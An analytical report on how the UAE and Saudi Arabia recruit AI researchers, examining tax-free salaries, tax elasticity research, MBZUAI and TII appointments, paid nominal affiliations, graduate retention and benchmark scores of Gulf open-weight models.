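Apart from companies such as G42, the best-known employers of AI researchers in the Gulf are three state-funded institutions. The King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) opened in 2009 on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon family of models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, opened in 2020 and had 140 faculty members by August 2026 (MBZUAI, 2026).

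### Pay without income tax

Neither country taxes salaries. John Armstrong, a recruiter in Dubai, told Alomar, in *AI salaries in UAE compete with US but a skills gap remains*, that pay in the UAE was usually on a par with American pay and sometimes slightly higher. Figures in the same article from Levels.fyi, a website that collects salaries, suggest otherwise. Converted into dollars, they are:

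| Job | Median yearly pay | Income tax |
|---|---|---|
| AI engineer in the United States | $242,000 | Yes |
| AI engineer in London or Berlin | $99,000 to $105,000 | Yes |
| Data scientist at G42 | $129,000 | None in the UAE |
| Machine-learning engineer at G42 | $111,000 | None in the UAE |

G42's $111,000 would leave the median American engineer, who earns $242,000, better off only if tax took more than about 54% of their current pay (1 − 111 ÷ 242), and very few people at that salary lose that much. American citizens have even less to gain, because they still owe US income tax when they work abroad. An engineer in London or Berlin, however, would earn slightly more at G42 before tax and much more after it.

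Alomar also reports that UAE employers other than start-ups rarely offer shares. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Abu Dhabi would therefore give up shares, which have made many AI researchers rich. But these figures are for ordinary engineers, and the UAE may pay far more to the few people who can lead the training of a large model. Their contracts are private.

The UAE's Golden Visas let selected skilled workers stay for up to ten years without depending on a single employer. In the United States, a foreign engineer on a temporary work visa may have to leave soon after losing a job.

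### How far a tax saving goes

The economists Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva measured how inventors respond to taxes in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016). They used patents to follow inventors in eight rich countries from 1977, and ranked the inventors by how often later patents cited their work. The best inventors usually earn enough to pay the top tax rate, while slightly less successful ones often don't. If a country raises its top rate and loses mainly the best inventors, tax is a more likely cause than a recession, which would affect both groups.

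They expressed the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of top inventors for each 1% change in the share of income they keep. It was about 1 for foreigners but only 0.03 for people in their own country. Applied to a country that cuts its tax rate from 50% to zero, the estimates give:

- Share of income kept: from 50% to 100%, so it doubles.
- Foreign top inventors: 2^1 = 2 times as many.
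- Domestic top inventors: 2^0.03 = about 1.02 times as many, or 2% more.

The UAE has never taxed salaries, so it can't attract more inventors by cutting that tax. If the estimate holds there, the UAE would have about half as many foreign top inventors if it taxed salaries at 50%. Inventors who would move there for the tax saving have probably already done so.

The estimate may not hold in the Gulf, because the eight countries all had large research industries and their tax rates usually changed by much less than 50 percentage points.

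Akcigit and his co-authors also found that inventors care less about a country's taxes when their company does more of its research there. An OpenAI researcher whose whole team is in San Francisco may be hard to move for the same reason. A rival employer can also match the tax saving. Going from a 50% tax to none doubles take-home pay, and Meta offered some researchers far more than that without asking them to leave California.

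### Who has moved to the Gulf

Eric Xing left Carnegie Mellon University to become MBZUAI's president. He praises the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it" in an announcement by MBZUAI (2026). Eran Segal, a computational biologist who came from Israel's Weizmann Institute, cites the data his division can use from a large study of human health and the Emirati Genome Program, which he calls unique to the university. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, became head of KAUST's AI initiative in 2021 and spoke of a new golden age for science in the region. He also kept a post in Switzerland.

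None of them mentioned money, but people rarely do in a university's press release. Their reasons are still plausible, since a higher salary in Boston wouldn't give a biologist access to the Emirati genome data.

The 24 people who joined MBZUAI's faculty between January and August 2026 are more typical. Only 13 took residential posts, and nine of those are assistant professors of some kind. The other 11 are affiliated, adjunct or visiting, and all but one are associate or full professors. Anil Jain, whose recent prize the university highlights, remains at Michigan State University. China's youth scheme had a similar problem, mostly attracting able scientists who did not yet have their own laboratories.

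Exceptions include Nikolaos Kyrpides, who joined as a residential professor after more than two decades at an American government genome institute, and Cedric Notredame, who came from a research centre in Barcelona. Both arrived in a year when Iran attacked targets in the Gulf, although they may have accepted their posts before the war.

### Moving a researcher or buying an affiliation

Some Saudi universities have paid scientists for the use of their names while getting little of their time. In 2011 the journal Science reported that King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, which is separate from KAUST, had offered the Harvard astronomer Robert Kirshner $72,000 a year. He would have to add the university to his entry on a list of highly cited researchers and spend a week or two on campus, though the time on campus was flexible. More than 60 leading scientists had signed similar contracts.

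Contracts like Kirshner's appeal to universities because they could raise a university's ranking without changing much in its laboratories. The Shanghai ranking bases 20% of a university's score on how many highly cited researchers it has.

In 2023 the Spanish newspaper El País reported that scientists in Spain were naming Saudi universities as their main employer in return for money. The University of Córdoba suspended one chemist, Rafael Luque, without pay for 13 years over his work for universities in Saudi Arabia and Russia. One company's list of highly cited researchers included 109 with a main post in Saudi Arabia in 2022 and 76 in 2023. Publicity probably caused much of the fall, but the company also excluded more than 1,000 people in 2023 over suspected misconduct.

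MBZUAI's part-time appointments differ in at least one respect because the university openly labels them and names each person's main employer. Visiting professors can also be useful if they supervise students or run projects. MBZUAI says it ranks tenth in the world on CSRankings across AI and related fields. CSRankings counts conference papers by full-time professors, so part-time appointments should not improve the university's position.

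The UAE has also opened laboratories where researchers already live. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, which builds the university's largest models, has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. These offices give the UAE real expertise, which a nominal affiliation does not, without requiring researchers to move. But staff in California can also join a competitor without moving, and they work under American law.

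### The people who built Falcon

TII had an early success with Falcon, whose 40-billion-parameter version topped a leading ranking of open models in May 2023. A 180-billion-parameter version followed in September.

Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier, who helped make Falcon, soon left TII for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and then founded the start-up Adaptive in Paris. Kahn (2024), in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup*, reports that Adaptive raised $20 million but does not say why the three had left TII.

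The French researchers may never have settled in Abu Dhabi. *Julien Launay*, a short biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation, lists him at TII from 2022 to 2023 and at LightOn, a Paris company, from 2019 to 2023. If those dates are right, he worked for both at once. TII would then have hired the team for a project, which is easier than persuading its members to emigrate but gives them less reason to stay.

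Others stayed in the country. Mérouane Debbah, a co-author of the Falcon paper, is now a professor in Abu Dhabi, according to Khalifa University's *Merouane Debbah*. Ebtesam Almazrouei, who led development of the early models, runs her own company, according to Constellation Research's *Dr. Ebtesam Almazrouei*. The Technology Innovation Institute (2024) made Hakim Hacid chief researcher of the Falcon unit. He had joined in 2022 from another university in the UAE.

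In February 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute committed $300 million to a foundation for open models, so money did not appear to be the main shortage. But the GFCC, an international federation of competitiveness councils, says it is still challenging to attract AI experts to the region, and quotes Hacid saying that the ability to bring in talent will help decide the race.

The computing has become easier, by a rough calculation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and Falcon-180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

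- Operations needed: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion = about 3.8 × 10^24.
- Speed of the 35,000 chips approved for G42, at 40% utilisation: 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second.
- Time needed: about 108,000 seconds, or 30 hours.

G42's cluster could repeat TII's largest training run in little more than a day, but deciding what else to train requires people who have recently made such decisions.

### Counting the people who stay

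Nearly 80% of MBZUAI's graduates stay in the UAE for work within their first year, according to the university's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University* (2026). The class of 2026 had 140 graduates, 30 of them Emirati. If 80% of that class (112 people) stayed, including every Emirati, then so did 82 of the 110 foreigners, or about 75%.

That is a high share for people with other options, but it covers only one year and mostly master's graduates, since just 11 of the 140 earned doctorates. The university also has not always counted the same way. Middle East AI News reported 80% for the previous year's alumni, but that figure included those who stayed for further study.

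More than 40 of MBZUAI's new doctoral students in 2026 had earned their master's degrees there. Dezhen Song, a vice provost, called this the clearest signal about the research environment, because the students "had every other option available to them" (MBZUAI). Some surely did, though a fully funded place at a familiar university is also the easiest option. Timothy Baldwin, the provost, told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that building talent would take generations and require more than funding and infrastructure (*How the Middle East’s Universities are Engineering a Talent Ecosystem*).

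Estimates for the whole region are less reliable. One consultancy's often-repeated estimates put 0.7% of the world's AI talent in the UAE and 0.4% in Saudi Arabia, which add up to the 1.1% that Alexander cites. These figures depend heavily on whom the consultancy counts as AI talent.

LinkedIn data on movement between countries show that the UAE gained a net 4.1 people with AI skills for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2024, and Saudi Arabia gained 1.61, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia & UAE surge ahead in global AI talent race* (2025). The same net gain produces a higher rate in a country with fewer members. A gain of 2,050 people would be 4.1 per 10,000 in a country with five million members, but about 0.1 in a country with 200 million. The data also don't distinguish the few people who can train a frontier model from others with AI skills.

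### Where the region's models stand

The models are better evidence of whether the Gulf has enough of those people. MBZUAI's first K2 Think model, released in September 2025, used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as its base (Dataconomy, 2025). By January 2026 the university had replaced Qwen with its own base model, according to MBZUAI (2026).

In September the university released K2 Horizon, six models with up to 375 billion parameters. Xing told Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, that progress depends on being able to examine and improve the technology. The university therefore published the training data and code as well as the weights. Chinese open-weight developers usually publish less. The additional material makes it somewhat easier to look for hidden influence.

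Artificial Analysis gave the largest K2 Horizon model 18 points on its index of general ability in November 2026.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent, China | 774 billion | 35 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, United States | 594 billion | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion | 26 |
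| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI, UAE | 375 billion | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection, United States | 501 billion | 18 |

K2 Horizon performs about as well as a model from an American start-up, which is respectable for an institute founded in May 2025. But it is far behind the best Chinese models, and slightly behind an Alibaba model with one-fourteenth as many parameters. Thinking Machines did much better, even after losing much of its founding team. The best closed models are even further ahead, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 at the top.

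Gulf laboratories are more competitive in Arabic-language models. TII released one in January 2026, and Computer Weekly reported that it led a ranking of Arabic models. Such models are useful to ministries and schools in the region, and larger companies have had less reason to specialise in Arabic.

### What researchers want from a country

Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Mobile*, asked 524 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences what mattered to them when they considered moving abroad. Most chose professional opportunities (91%), lifestyle and culture (79%), the political climate (66%) and personal relations (60%). Just under half chose easy immigration or incentives from the destination country.

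The survey's six factors did not include pay, so the results can't show whether pay matters less than politics. Respondents could also tick as many factors as they liked, so the results show how many people care about a factor but not how much they would give up for it. The survey dates from 2019, and only 17% of those contacted completed it.

The results still suggest where the Gulf is strong and weak in recruiting. Among respondents living in the United States, 69% considered visa problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there, and a Golden Visa avoids such problems. Money can also buy some professional opportunities, such as chips and a well-funded laboratory, but it can't easily buy experienced colleagues or a different political climate. Researchers living in Asia chose the political climate as a factor less often than those in Europe, so they may be easier for the Gulf to recruit.

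"Political climate" could mean democracy, safety or how a country treats immigrants. A more specific dispute concerned EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language and AI, which the Association for Computational Linguistics held in Abu Dhabi in December 2022. Queer in AI, a group of LGBTQ researchers, objected to the location because the UAE criminalises same-sex relations. Defenders of the location argued that many researchers from Asia and Africa struggle to get visas for conferences in Europe and North America. The organisers also let people take part online.

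Both sides were concerned about who could attend, and each location would have excluded somebody. The dispute shows that rights matter to some researchers, but not how many, because those who complained publicly may be unusual and others may have quietly stayed away. Attending online was also a much smaller sacrifice than refusing a well-paid job would be. Even so, a gay researcher who thinks a week in Abu Dhabi is too dangerous is unlikely, whatever the salary, to move there with a partner.
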